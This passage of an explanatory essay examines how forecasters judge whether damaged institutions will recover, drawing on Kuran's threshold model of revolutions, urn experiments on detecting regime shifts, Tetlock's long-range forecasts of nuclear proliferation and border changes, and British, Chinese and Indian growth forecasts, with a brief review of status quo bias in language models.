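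This can mislead anyone who estimates the half-life of a setback from past dips. Suppose there are 50 inspectors and a scandal makes 20 firms cheat for a year. The pressure is still 130, and all the firms obey the next year. Ten such scandals would give the regulator a perfect record of quick recovery, but only from small shocks. A scandal that makes 40 firms cheat lowers the pressure to 110, and the industry does not recover.

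### Ten people and a protest

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses a similar model to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. When people decide which side to support in public, they weigh the rewards of siding with the stronger camp, and the punishment they avoid by doing so, against the psychological discomfort of hiding what they really think. Kuran calls this hiding preference falsification. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already support the opposition before they will do so too. The threshold is lower for people who dislike the government more.

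*Now out of Never* (1991) applies the idea to the fall of communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989. Its logic is easiest to see with ten people, each of whom protests once a certain percentage of the group already does:

| Group | Thresholds of its ten members (%) | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| B | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |

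In Group A, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because one person is only 10% of the group and everyone else needs at least 20%. In Group B, the person with a threshold of 10 joins the first protester. Two protesters make 20%, which brings out a third, and so on until nine people are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays at home.

The groups differ by ten points in one person's threshold, and their average thresholds are 47 and 46. Before the protest, a poll asking people which side they supported would find one open opponent in each group. A secret ballot would better measure how many people dislike the government, but not how many others each voter needs to see in the street before joining, which the voters may not know themselves. The average threshold is also a poor guide. A group with one threshold of 0 and nine of 20 has an average of just 18, but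 it would still have only one protester.

A large protest can also start in Group A. Suppose the police beat the person with a threshold of 40, who joins the protest out of anger. That makes two protesters, enough to bring out both people with thresholds of 20, and the protest again grows to nine. By then the angry recruit has a reason to stay even after calming down. To reverse this, the government must send home eight of the nine at once, because if two remained, they would start the cascade again.

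Kuran's graphs show the same structure, with a tipping point between two stable levels of support. In one example, public support for the opposition is stable at 0% or 80%. If people come to expect support below 50%, it falls to 0%, and if they expect more than 50%, it rises to 80%. When the opposition gets better at rewarding its supporters, the tipping point drops to 20% and the upper stable level rises to 100%, but public support remains at 0%, so an observer sees no difference. In another example, a big shift in people's incentives raises open opposition from 0% to only 5%, because opinion still favours the government too much for the cascade to continue.

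Kuran's historical evidence is a set of confident mistakes by well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would put the unrest down. In early 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Kuran chose these cases because they were surprises, so they show that outward calm can mislead but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

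There is some evidence beyond the cases. In *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, Makowsky and Rubin (2013) simulated societies and found that where authority is more centralised, people hide their views more and cascades are larger. They say that an analysis of real data supports these links. In a study published in *Science*, Damon Centola and colleagues tested tipping directly by having small groups settle on a shared convention and planting members who pushed for a different one. *Groups Change Their Mind At This Tipping Point, Research Finds* reports that a minority of about 25% was enough to turn the rest. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* includes the objections that the experiment matched people in pairs, while real norms spread through families, crowds and media, and that by the experimenters'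 own theory the threshold should vary with the setting. Neither 25% nor any other fixed figure can therefore be applied to institutions generally.

### How much a long calm is worth

Suppose a quiet country is equally likely to be contented or to resemble Group A, where one push would start an uprising, and that in the second case such a push has a 5% chance of coming each year. After twenty quiet years, the chance that the country resembles Group A has fallen from 50% to 26%, so the calm is weaker evidence of contentment than most people would guess. If the hidden discontent could have built up only in the last three years, the earlier seventeen don't count as evidence, and the chance falls only to 46%.

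Where people can speak freely, polls, strikes, resignations and lawsuits show discontent before it reaches the tipping point, so they are a better guide for forecasters than how long the country has been calm. If people hide their views, a country can look equally calm whether they are content or close to revolt. This problem remains after a successful uprising. Kuran notes that revolutionary governments repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution, partly because the new leaders remember how fast their predecessors' support collapsed.

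Hidden views can also make a setback look more permanent than it is. If inspectors under a new, politically loyal director pretend to approve of lax enforcement, the regulator's rating will appear to have settled at 60. But most of them may be willing to object once a few colleagues do, and the rating could then recover in months. A long calm at 60 is therefore weak evidence of regime change, just as a long calm at 80 was weak evidence that the regulator was safe.

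### Signs that a mechanism is still working

Since ratings alone seldom settle the question, a forecaster can look for each mechanism directly.

| Mechanism | What an observer would see if it were still working |
|---|---|
| Public opinion | After a cut, more people say the government does too little, and politicians change policy in response |
| Alternation in power | Governments lose elections and leave office, and their successors repeal what they opposed |
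| Courts and other outside bodies | Judges rule against the government in cases it cares about, and officials obey |
| Increasing returns | Firms, lawyers and officials keep investing in the new arrangement, and the cost of going back rises each year |
| Larger majority needed to undo | Most legislators vote to reverse the change, and it stays in force |
| Loss of staff, skills and expectations | Budgets and posts return, but experienced people do not, and firms still ignore the regulator |
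| Two stable states | The original cause has gone, but behaviour has not changed back |
| Hidden views | Public statements are nearly unanimous, while anonymous surveys, leaks or resignations suggest otherwise |

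## Experiments on detecting change and favouring the status quo

Forecasters who find a sign that an institution has changed, such as a minister ignoring a court order, have to decide how far it should move their estimate. Psychologists have tested how well people do this in laboratory tasks that have a calculable right answer. One urn holds mostly red balls and another mostly blue. A computer starts by drawing from the red urn, but before each draw it may switch to the blue urn, and it never switches back. Subjects see only the colours of the balls drawn and judge whether the switch has happened. In the regulator example, the red urn corresponds to the old level of 80, the blue urn to the new level of 60, and a blue ball to a bad report.

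### The right answer with two urns

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, gave their subjects everything they needed for a correct answer, which follows from Bayes' rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the switch has already happened and *q* the chance of a switch before each draw. Let *d* be the number of times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. The calculation has two steps:

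1. Before the next ball appears, raise the probability to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*, because the switch may have just happened.
2. Turn the result into odds by dividing it by one minus itself. Multiply the odds by *d* if the ball is blue, or divide them by *d* if it is red.

Suppose *q* is 5% and three-quarters of the balls in each urn have its main colour, so *d* is 3. Before the first ball, the probability of a switch is 5%, or odds of 0.053. A blue ball triples the odds to 0.158, a probability of 13.6%. Before the second ball, the chance of a new switch raises this to 18%, or odds of 0.219. If the second ball is also blue, the odds triple to 0.657, a probability of 39.6%. A third blue ball would raise the probability to 69%, whereas a red one would lower it to 20%.

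After one blue ball, then, the old urn is still about six times as likely as the new one. The same balls mean something quite different when the chance of a switch or the mix in the urns changes:

| Chance of a switch before each draw | Share of each urn in its main colour | Probability of a switch after one blue ball | After two blue balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 75% | 14% | 40% |
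| 5% | 90% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 60% | 27% | 52% |
| 20% | 75% | 43% | 78% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 96% |

### System neglect

Massey and Wu expected people to react mainly to the colours and too little to *q* and *d*, the two numbers that describe the system producing them. They call this system neglect. Someone who always answers 60% after two blue balls gives a figure far too high for the first row of the table and far too low for the last. System neglect therefore leads to overreaction when the system is stable and signals are noisy, and to underreaction when change is common and signals are clear.

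The idea comes from earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on the strength and weight of evidence. Suppose a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails, and you have to say which. How well the flips support heads depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is four for 32 heads in 60 flips and three for four heads in five, so the longer record is better evidence, even though the shorter one looks more convincing.

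In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. The sequences came from 12 systems, which combined a 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% chance of a switch with urns that had 60%, 75% or 90% of their balls in their main colour. After every ball, subjects gave the probability that the switch had happened, and Massey and Wu paid them according to their accuracy. When a blue ball appeared, the typical subject raised the estimate by about 8 percentage points, compared with 16 under Bayes' rule. Subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 systems.

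The shortfall was greatest in points when switches were common and signals clear, with subjects moving by 12 points instead of 23. When switches were rare and signals noisy, they moved by 2 points instead of 6. The second shortfall is larger as a share of the correct move, so this comparison alone is weak support for system neglect. A model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers provides better support. Subjects behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3%, and a 20% chance only 10%. They treated a ball that was 1.5 times as likely under the new urn as if it were twice as likely, and one that was nine times as likely as if it were between five and six times as likely.

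Random slips could produce a similar pattern, because when the right answer is close to 100%, nearly all slips are on the low side. The second experiment avoided this by using sequences whose correct answers were close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every system. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give 41% when the urns are 60% pure and the chance of a switch is 5%. The order red, red, blue, red, blue, red also gives 41% when the urns are 80% pure and the chance of a switch is 15%. The 32 subjects tended to give higher answers when the colours suggested a switch and the system did not, and lower answers when the system suggested a switch and the colours did not. For 29 of them, most comparisons between systems went in the predicted direction.

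In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for someone using Bayes' rule, and they changed their prediction 42% more often than they should have. They should have started predicting blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. In the noisiest and most stable system they started when that probability was 11% on average, but in the clearest and least stable one they waited until it was 90%.

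Overall, the same kind of students were too slow when they estimated probabilities and too quick when they had to choose a colour. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a number start from their last number and adjust it too little, while people choosing between red and blue are tempted to follow the latest ball. System neglect predicts only in which systems people will overreact or underreact compared with other systems, not whether forecasters in general will be too slow or too quick to announce a regime change.

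### Is an eroding institution a stable case or an unstable one?

We might expect people to overreact because long-established institutions rarely change for good and much of the evidence about them is noisy. Suppose a lasting decline begins in 2% of years, and a bad report is only 1.5 times likelier after it has begun than before. One bad report should then raise the probability of a lasting decline to 3%, and three in a row should raise it to 13%, so anyone who concludes after three bad reports that the regulator has declined for good would be overreacting.

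But some signs are much clearer than a rating, and in some periods change is common. Suppose the government has already taken over several similar agencies, so the yearly chance of a lasting change is 20%. It then dismisses the regulator's whole board by decree, which is nine times as likely if the regulator's independence is over as if it isn't. The dismissal should raise the probability of a lasting change to 69%, so anyone who waits for next year's rating before updating is underreacting.

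An old regulator judged by its ratings resembles the stable, noisy urns. If the evidence is instead a rewritten statute, change may still be rare but the signal is clear. System neglect then makes no firm prediction, because people overrate the chance of a switch but underrate the signal. Scholars of democracy disagree about how stable their cases are. Levitsky and Way, who complain of extreme pessimism in their field, are in effect accusing colleagues of overreacting in a fairly stable world. Kaufman's list of recovering countries whose troubles were not over suggests a less stable one. Studying a single country more closely will not settle this, because the yearly chance of a switch has to be estimated from other cases. The estimate is low if those cases are rich, old democracies, and much higher if they are countries whose leaders have recently attacked the courts.

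### Whether practice helps

Subjects in the first experiments faced a new system in every sequence, so they had little chance to learn any one system. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students a single system for 20 paid sequences, and after each sequence showed them which urn every ball had come from. The students earned 14.7% less than they would have by using Bayes' rule. In the last four sequences, 40 of 48 comparisons between systems were still in the direction of system neglect. Students improved mostly where signals were very clear.

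Li and colleagues' explanation is that many people seem to add a fixed amount to their estimate after a blue ball and subtract another fixed amount after a red one. The best amount to add is 5 points when the urns are 60% pure and the chance of a switch is 2%, and 58 points when the urns are 90% pure and the chance of a switch is 20%. Someone who always adds 25 points therefore overreacts in the first system and underreacts in the second.

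People need feedback that carries over from one sequence to the next to find better amounts, and often it does not. In one system with clear signals and rare switches, the best rule for one sequence earned an average of 76 cents on the others, out of a possible 80. In a system with weaker signals and more frequent switches, the best rule for one sequence produced results on the others ranging from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents, so a student who drew the natural lesson from that sequence could easily have done worse on the next.

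This is discouraging for anyone hoping that years of watching institutions will cure the problem. The students got immediate, unambiguous feedback, while a forecaster may wait ten years to learn whether a regulator recovered, and may see only a few such cases in a career. Li and colleagues suggest waiting a set time before acting on signs of change, which should reduce false alarms. But where change is common and signals are clear, people already react too slowly, and a waiting period would probably make that worse.

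### Brain imaging and a rival explanation

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (*eLife*), Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the urn task while scanning subjects' brains. They ran three experiments with 30 subjects each. Two were controls, one with no possible switch and one in which subjects only typed numbers. Subjects behaved much as before, treating switch chances of 1%, 5% and 10% as if they were roughly 4%, 5% and 7%.

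Individual differences in sensitivity to how informative the balls were correlated with activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions, while differences in sensitivity to the chance of a switch correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. One reviewer worried that some of the brain results might reflect the passing of time, since a switch becomes more likely with every ball. Wang and colleagues responded with an analysis that controls for this. The behavioural results matter more for a forecaster, because the scans do not show how to correct the error.

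The same reviewer argued that other mechanisms could produce the behaviour. Subjects may pull every number they are given towards the average of the whole experiment, so that 1% becomes 4% and 10% becomes 7%. Some may ignore the numbers, or shade their answers towards 50%. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had dealt with such explanations by using medians and by matching the correct answers across systems.

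That reply works against explanations based on random slips or answers that drift towards 50%, but not against a pull towards an average. Someone who thinks every switch chance is close to 5% will also answer too high in stable systems and too low in unstable ones, even when the correct answers match. The experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence because each student saw only one system, so had no range to average over. The pattern persisted but was somewhat weaker than in 2005, which would fit a pull towards the average explaining part of it. Students may still have been pulled towards an average they had formed in everyday life.

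The two explanations lead to different advice. Forecasters who don't know how often regulators change for good should move an uncertain estimate towards the average of similar cases. This is a mistake only when someone has told them the exact rate, as in the laboratory.

### Language models as judges

Many people now ask language models for such judgements, so it matters whether the models favour the status quo. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated in 1988 that people have a status quo bias, meaning that they prefer an option because it is the current one. Studies of language models conflict. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning repeated the 1988 experiment with models and got similar results to those from people. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested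 20 models on management decisions and found that on average they leaned towards change.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out that earlier prompts often combined a label marking an option as the current one, a pre-filled default, and a hint that somebody recommends it. Jhang separated these in 32 everyday decisions and asked models how likely an option was to be better for the person. The models were told that the label or default was random and that switching was free. Across six model configurations, moving the label shifted the answer by −1.6 to +0.6 points, and moving the default shifted it by −1.4 to +1.5. None of these effects was clearly different from zero. Informed advice, however, shifted the answers by more than 5 points in every configuration. Some of the earlier "status quo bias" may therefore have been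 a reasonable response to an implied recommendation. The test can't rule out small effects, and for the smallest model the effect of the label could plausibly be from −10 to +7 points.

Judging which option suits a person is also a different task from forecasting whether an institution will recover. For a damaged regulator, favouring the status quo could mean predicting a return to the old rating of 80 or predicting that the rating stays at 60. In practice, models also tend to stick to their earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), this tendency vanished when the experimenters attributed the earlier answer to a different model. Someone who wants a revised forecast may do better to ask in a new conversation.

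### When nobody supplies the numbers

The urn experiments leave out several features of politics. Each ball is drawn independently, while a single shock can depress a regulator's ratings for years. If a regulator normally rates 80 and shocks have a two-year half-life, one bad director can produce annual ratings of 60, 66, 70 and 73. A forecaster who treated these as four independent blue balls, each three times as likely after a switch, and assumed a 5% chance of a switch before each one would put the probability of a lasting change at 88%. The switch to the blue urn is also permanent, whereas a new government may rebuild a regulator. The subjects have no stake in which urn is in use. Massey and Wu expect people with an interest in the old regime to notice its end later than people who benefit from the new one.

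The biggest difference is that the experimenter tells subjects the chance of a switch. This matters a lot, at least for language models. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. When a scenario stated the base rate, the models repeated it and leaned neither way. When they had to infer the probability, 14 leaned towards the good outcome and two towards the bad one.

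Human forecasters of real institutions also have to infer the yearly chance of a lasting change, and small differences in their estimates have large effects. If a bad year is three times as likely after a lasting change as before it, two bad years in a row imply a 20% probability that one has occurred when the yearly chance is 2%, 40% when it is 5%, and 78% when it is 20%. So two forecasters can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same record and still disagree about whether an institution will recover.

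## Scored forecasts of borders, nuclear weapons and economic growth

Checking an estimate of how often institutions change for good requires waiting, sometimes for decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has waited longer than most to check forecasts, scored experts' probability forecasts of political and economic events one, three and five years ahead in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On their own subjects, experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies when they forecast changes of leader or policy, or economic indicators. Critics often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The book had no evidence about horizons longer than five years.

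*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that a small side project had collected for 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts fell due in 2022.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates were countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, plus one entry for terrorists and other non-state groups. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a secessionist movement would take territory and win recognition from at least one other state, or whether war or negotiation would move a border.

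Four of the 13 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, as did 11 of the 34, and nine of the 34 counted as specialists on border disputes and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects and looked for questions of intermediate difficulty, harder than whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb but easier than who would be the American president in 25 years. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%) ended in a change. The five nuclear changes involved three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years and India only in 1988. The border changes included the secession of South Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

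The researchers compared the forecasters with two benchmarks. The no-change forecast gives every event a probability of zero, so its Brier score equals the share of events that happen. The base-rate forecast gives every question a probability equal to the share of questions where change occurred, for example 12% for the nuclear questions over 25 years. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating this benchmark takes skill.

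| Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear, 25 years | Nuclear, all horizons | Borders, 25 years | Borders, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.057 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0.097 |

Forecasters beat both benchmarks on both subjects, but specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the nuclear declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Border specialists gave 37% to the border changes that happened and 14% to those that did not, while generalists gave 41% and 14%.

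The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that the steps to a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of how borders move. They suggest that a few questions might reproduce the nuclear specialists' judgements: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could stop it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

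Averaging the forecasts also helped, especially at 25 years, where much of the disagreement between forecasters seems to have been random error.

### Too much proliferation, too little border change

The forecasters made errors in both directions. On average, their 25-year probabilities for new nuclear powers were 6 percentage points too high. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to overestimate the most, since a dangerous world makes their field more important, but the specialists' probabilities were 4 points too high and the generalists' were 6 points too high. When generalists gave a country a better than even chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists.

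For borders, the average forecast probability of a change was about 3 percentage points too low at 5 and 25 years and 1 point too low at 10 years. The researchers describe only the five-year shortfall as statistically significant, but their table shows that the 25-year shortfall is too. Part of the shortfall may come from the answer scale, which ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The instructions were to round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who estimated a 4% chance of change in each five-year period would have answered zero for the first five years, even though the chance of change over 25 years would be 18%.

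### How small risks add up

Let *f* be the chance of an event in one period and *T* the number of periods. If *f* stays the same and the periods are independent, the chance that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − *f*)ᵀ, so the chance of at least one event is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war compounds to 63% over a century. People who add up the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. A regulator with a 2% chance of lasting damage each year has an 18% chance of it over ten years and a 40% chance over 25.

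Earlier experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people asked for a probability often judge how prone a country is to the event instead. They may decide that a regime is aggressive or a border is stable, but these labels don't specify a time span. They turn the label into a number for the first period, and that number then keeps their later answers low.

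The 1988 and 1997 forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, by an average of 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and 8 points between 10 and 25. But when their five-year figure was 10% or more, their later figures were mostly below what the formula gives. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. In the 1997 survey, their average forecasts for nuclear war were 11% over 25 years and 40% over 100, and the formula gives 37% over 100 years. Generalists' average forecasts were 18% and 42%, and the formula gives 55% over 100 years.

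But the formula is only right if the risk is constant, and for borders it does not seem to have been. Borders had changed in four of the 40 questions after 5 years, five after 10 years and nine after 25. Based on the first five years, the formula would have predicted about eight changes after 10 years and sixteen after 25. Tetlock and colleagues reject the possibility that border risk varied over time in this period, but their counts fit it well.

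The counts would also fit a mixture of safe and vulnerable borders. Suppose that half of all regulators can never collapse and the other half have a 4% chance of collapsing each year. The average yearly chance is 2%, but the chance that a randomly chosen regulator collapses within 25 years is 32%, because the survivors are increasingly the safe ones. A forecaster who gave a border a 20% chance of changing within five years may likewise have been thinking of one crisis that would soon end, whether or not the border changed. The formula would turn that 20% into 67% over 25 years, which could be much too high. Forecasters whose estimates rise slowly as the period gets longer may therefore be making an error about compounding or allowing for uncertainty about which kind of case they face.

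### Forecasters who expected a new era

In 1997 the researchers also asked whether world politics was being transformed, with the old rule that the strong do what they will becoming irrelevant, or whether calculations of power would continue to dominate it. This was close to asking whether the forecasters believed in a regime change.

Tetlock and colleagues expected people who believed in a transformation to think that nuclear weapons were becoming less useful, but they gave higher probabilities of nuclear war at every horizon. The correlation between expecting continuity and forecasting nuclear war was between −0.37 and −0.47. No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so the higher forecasts were less accurate at the two horizons that have passed. Yet the researchers say the more accurate forecasters on this question saw nuclear deterrence as robust, counted fewer near misses in the Cold War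 and knew more about proliferation. They do not mention belief in continuity, so it probably made little difference to accuracy.

The result is also hard to interpret because the question did not specify the kind of transformation. Someone who expected a peaceful world order and someone who expected chaos could have given the same answer.

### How much weight the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study's samples were small, that the forecasters took about a minute per country, and that the forecasters largely decided for themselves whether they counted as specialists. They also concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

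The nuclear specialists' advantage depends on three countries. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, but each country appears at three overlapping horizons and most appear in both years, so the reported significance levels overstate the evidence. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger. A nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking on the war question, giving specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and generalists 0.73.

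The study shows that people can sometimes tell which stable-looking situations will change, but it included no questions about whether changes would reverse. This is its main limitation for someone judging a damaged institution. Economic forecasts are better evidence on recovery because official forecasters publish them regularly and anyone can check them.

### British productivity after 2008

British output per hour worked grew by a little over 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis. By mid-2017 it was only 0.5% higher than at the end of 2007, about 21% below the earlier trend. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the official forecasts since 2010, repeatedly predicted a recovery during those years.

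The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) explains why. The OBR had assumed that the factors holding productivity back, "whatever they might be", would disappear within the five-year forecast period and that growth would return to its pre-crisis average. It then lowered the assumption in stages:

| Date of forecast | Yearly productivity growth assumed for the end of the forecast period |
|---|---|
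| Before March 2016 | 2.2% |
| March 2016 | 2.0% |
| November 2016 and March 2017 | 1.8% |
| November 2017 | 1.2% |
| November 2025 | 1.0% |

In March 2015 the OBR forecast that output per hour would grow by 5.2% between the end of 2014 and mid-2017. A year later it forecast 3.2% for the same period. Actual growth was zero. The OBR also compared eight of its productivity forecasts, made between June 2010 and March 2017, with growth over the following year, and growth fell short of the forecast every time. If misses were equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be 1 in 256.

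Checking only the forecasts of total output would not have revealed the weak productivity, because employment grew faster than expected every time and offset it. Four of the eight output forecasts were too low, three were too high and one was right.

The OBR had reasons to expect productivity to recover. At first it thought that firms were keeping workers they did not need until demand returned. Later it put more weight on damaged banks, which were slow to move money from weak firms to strong ones. Then it expected a shortage of workers to push up wages and force firms to become more efficient. Firms started hiring again, the banks rebuilt their finances and unemployment fell to 4.3%, but productivity stayed flat. It grew by 1.5% in the year to the end of 2016, which looked like the expected recovery, but output per hour fell in the first half of 2017.

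*The Missing Link*, from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a London research institute, is harsher. It blames the "statistical quirk" of expecting a return to the mean growth rate instead of analysing how productivity was changing. That gives too little credit to the OBR's explanations, but they had little effect on the forecast. When one explanation failed, the OBR replaced it with another and kept forecasting a return to the same average, like the model of the regulator that still assumes a long-run level of 80.

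Other forecasters made the same mistake. In November 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, overestimated productivity growth in 2015 and 2016 for all seven of the largest advanced economies. The US Congressional Budget Office also repeatedly cut its productivity forecasts.

The cut of November 2017 was the largest the OBR had made, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025). The OBR still expected productivity growth to return to its old average, but later than the five-year forecast covered. Its long-term projections in 2018 had growth rising to 2.0% a year from 2030–31. The OBR acknowledges in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, which uses data from March 2025, that its successive forecasts were too optimistic. In November 2025 it cut them again, to 0.7% for 2026, rising to 1.0% by 2030, as Moore reported in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity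 Growth Forecast*.

Those who oppose such cuts point out that the recent figures are unreliable. *Navigating in the fog*, by the British think tank IPPR, notes that before the pandemic official estimates of annual productivity growth typically moved by about 0.6 percentage points in the three years after publication. Revisions of that size are a good reason not to react to one bad year, but they cannot explain the 2-point gap between the 2.2% that the OBR assumed and the 0.2% a year that Britain averaged in the five years to 2017.

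### China and India

Forecasters of Chinese and Indian growth started from the recent trend. Between 2000 and 2010, output per person grew by 9.7% a year in China and 6.0% in India. In 2012 the OECD forecast growth of 6.6% a year for China and 6.7% for India from 2011 to 2030. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) argued that such forecasts ignored the best-established fact about economic growth, that unusually fast growth rarely lasts.

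They compared growth rates across decades for up to 142 countries. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and in the next was between 0.24 and 0.36, and usually lower between decades further apart. Allowing for poorer countries' tendency to catch up, they estimated that a country whose growth is 3 percentage points above average in one decade will be about 1 point above average in the next.

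Pritchett and Summers also looked at 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year for at least eight years. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and median growth in the following episode was 2.1%, about the world average. China's run since 1977 was already the longest on record. They said that rapid growth usually slows, and were much more confident that growth would slow than about how or when.

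Extrapolation can look better than it is when a country grows at an average rate. Pritchett and Summers projected Danish income 94 years to 2010 using the 1890 to 1916 growth rate of 1.9% a year, and came within about 1% of the actual figure. But 1.9% is close to the world average, so a forecaster who expected regression to the mean would have made almost the same forecast.

One of their supporting arguments is weaker. They list 22 countries that had been growing faster than average before a large, rapid move to democracy. Growth then slowed in 21 of them, and the average slowdown across all 22 was 3.5 percentage points. They take this as a warning for China. But the countries had been growing at 4.8% a year on average, so we would expect a slowdown of about 2 points from regression to the mean alone. Democratisation can account for the remaining 1.5 points at most.

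Official figures now allow a rough check of the forecasts:

| Growth in output per person, % a year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2000–2010 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| OECD forecast for 2011–2030 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Pritchett and Summers's regression for 2013–2023 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Actual, 2013–2025 (approximate) | 5.5 | 5 |

Both countries grew more slowly than the OECD had forecast and faster than the regression implied. For China, the regression was about half a percentage point too low, while extending the 2000–2010 rate would have given a forecast about 4 points too high. For India, the regression was too low by nearly as much as the 2000–2010 rate was too high, so neither was clearly more accurate. The International Monetary Fund's shorter-term forecasts, made in 2013 for 2014 to 2018, were about right for China and roughly a point too low for India, although Pritchett and Summers had criticised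 them for assuming too much persistence.

This check is limited because the pandemic lowered both averages, many economists doubt China's official figures, and the OECD's forecast runs to 2030. Pritchett and Summers's regression also predicts that Chinese growth will fall to 3.3% a year between 2023 and 2033, but official growth was still about 5% in 2024 and 2025.

### The old average or the recent trend

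Both sets of forecasters started from a default, and the default largely determined which way they could go wrong. The earlier formula for mean reversion expresses the choice, with *b* as the share of the gap that remains:

forecast = average + *b* × (recent rate − average)

A *b* of 0 means a full return to the average, and a *b* of 1 means no return. The OBR's *b* for the end of its forecast period was 0 until March 2016. When the OBR cut its forecast to 1.2% in November 2017, *b* rose to nearly a half, if the average is taken as 2.1% and the recent rate as 0.2%. With a world average of 2%, the OECD's forecast implied a *b* of about 0.6 for China and slightly more than 1 for India. China actually kept a little under half of its lead over the world average, and India kept about three-quarters.

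A general bias towards good news could also explain why the official forecasts for Britain and China were both too high. But the same defaults sometimes make forecasts too low. Pritchett and Summers recall that forecasters in the early 2000s were pessimistic about Africa because they extrapolated its poor record, but African countries then became a majority of the world's fastest-growing economies.

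Neither default is safe everywhere. Pritchett and Summers found that slumps end faster than booms. For 1980 to 2011, the average *b* was 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.065 for those growing more slowly. With British productivity growing 0.2% a year against an average of 2%, a *b* of 0.065 gives a forecast of 1.9%, almost the same as the OBR's. The rule that corrected the excessive forecasts for China would have produced an excessive forecast for Britain, and a forecaster could not have known this from the growth figures alone.

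For the regulator whose rating fell from 80 to 60, a value of *b* estimated from comparable declines is a better starting point than either the old average or the latest rating, but it describes an average case. The nuclear specialists did better than a base rate because they could identify the countries that had an active weapons programme and faced a serious threat. For a regulator, the equivalent evidence is the state of its statute, budget and staff.

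## Forecasts of democratic decline in the United States

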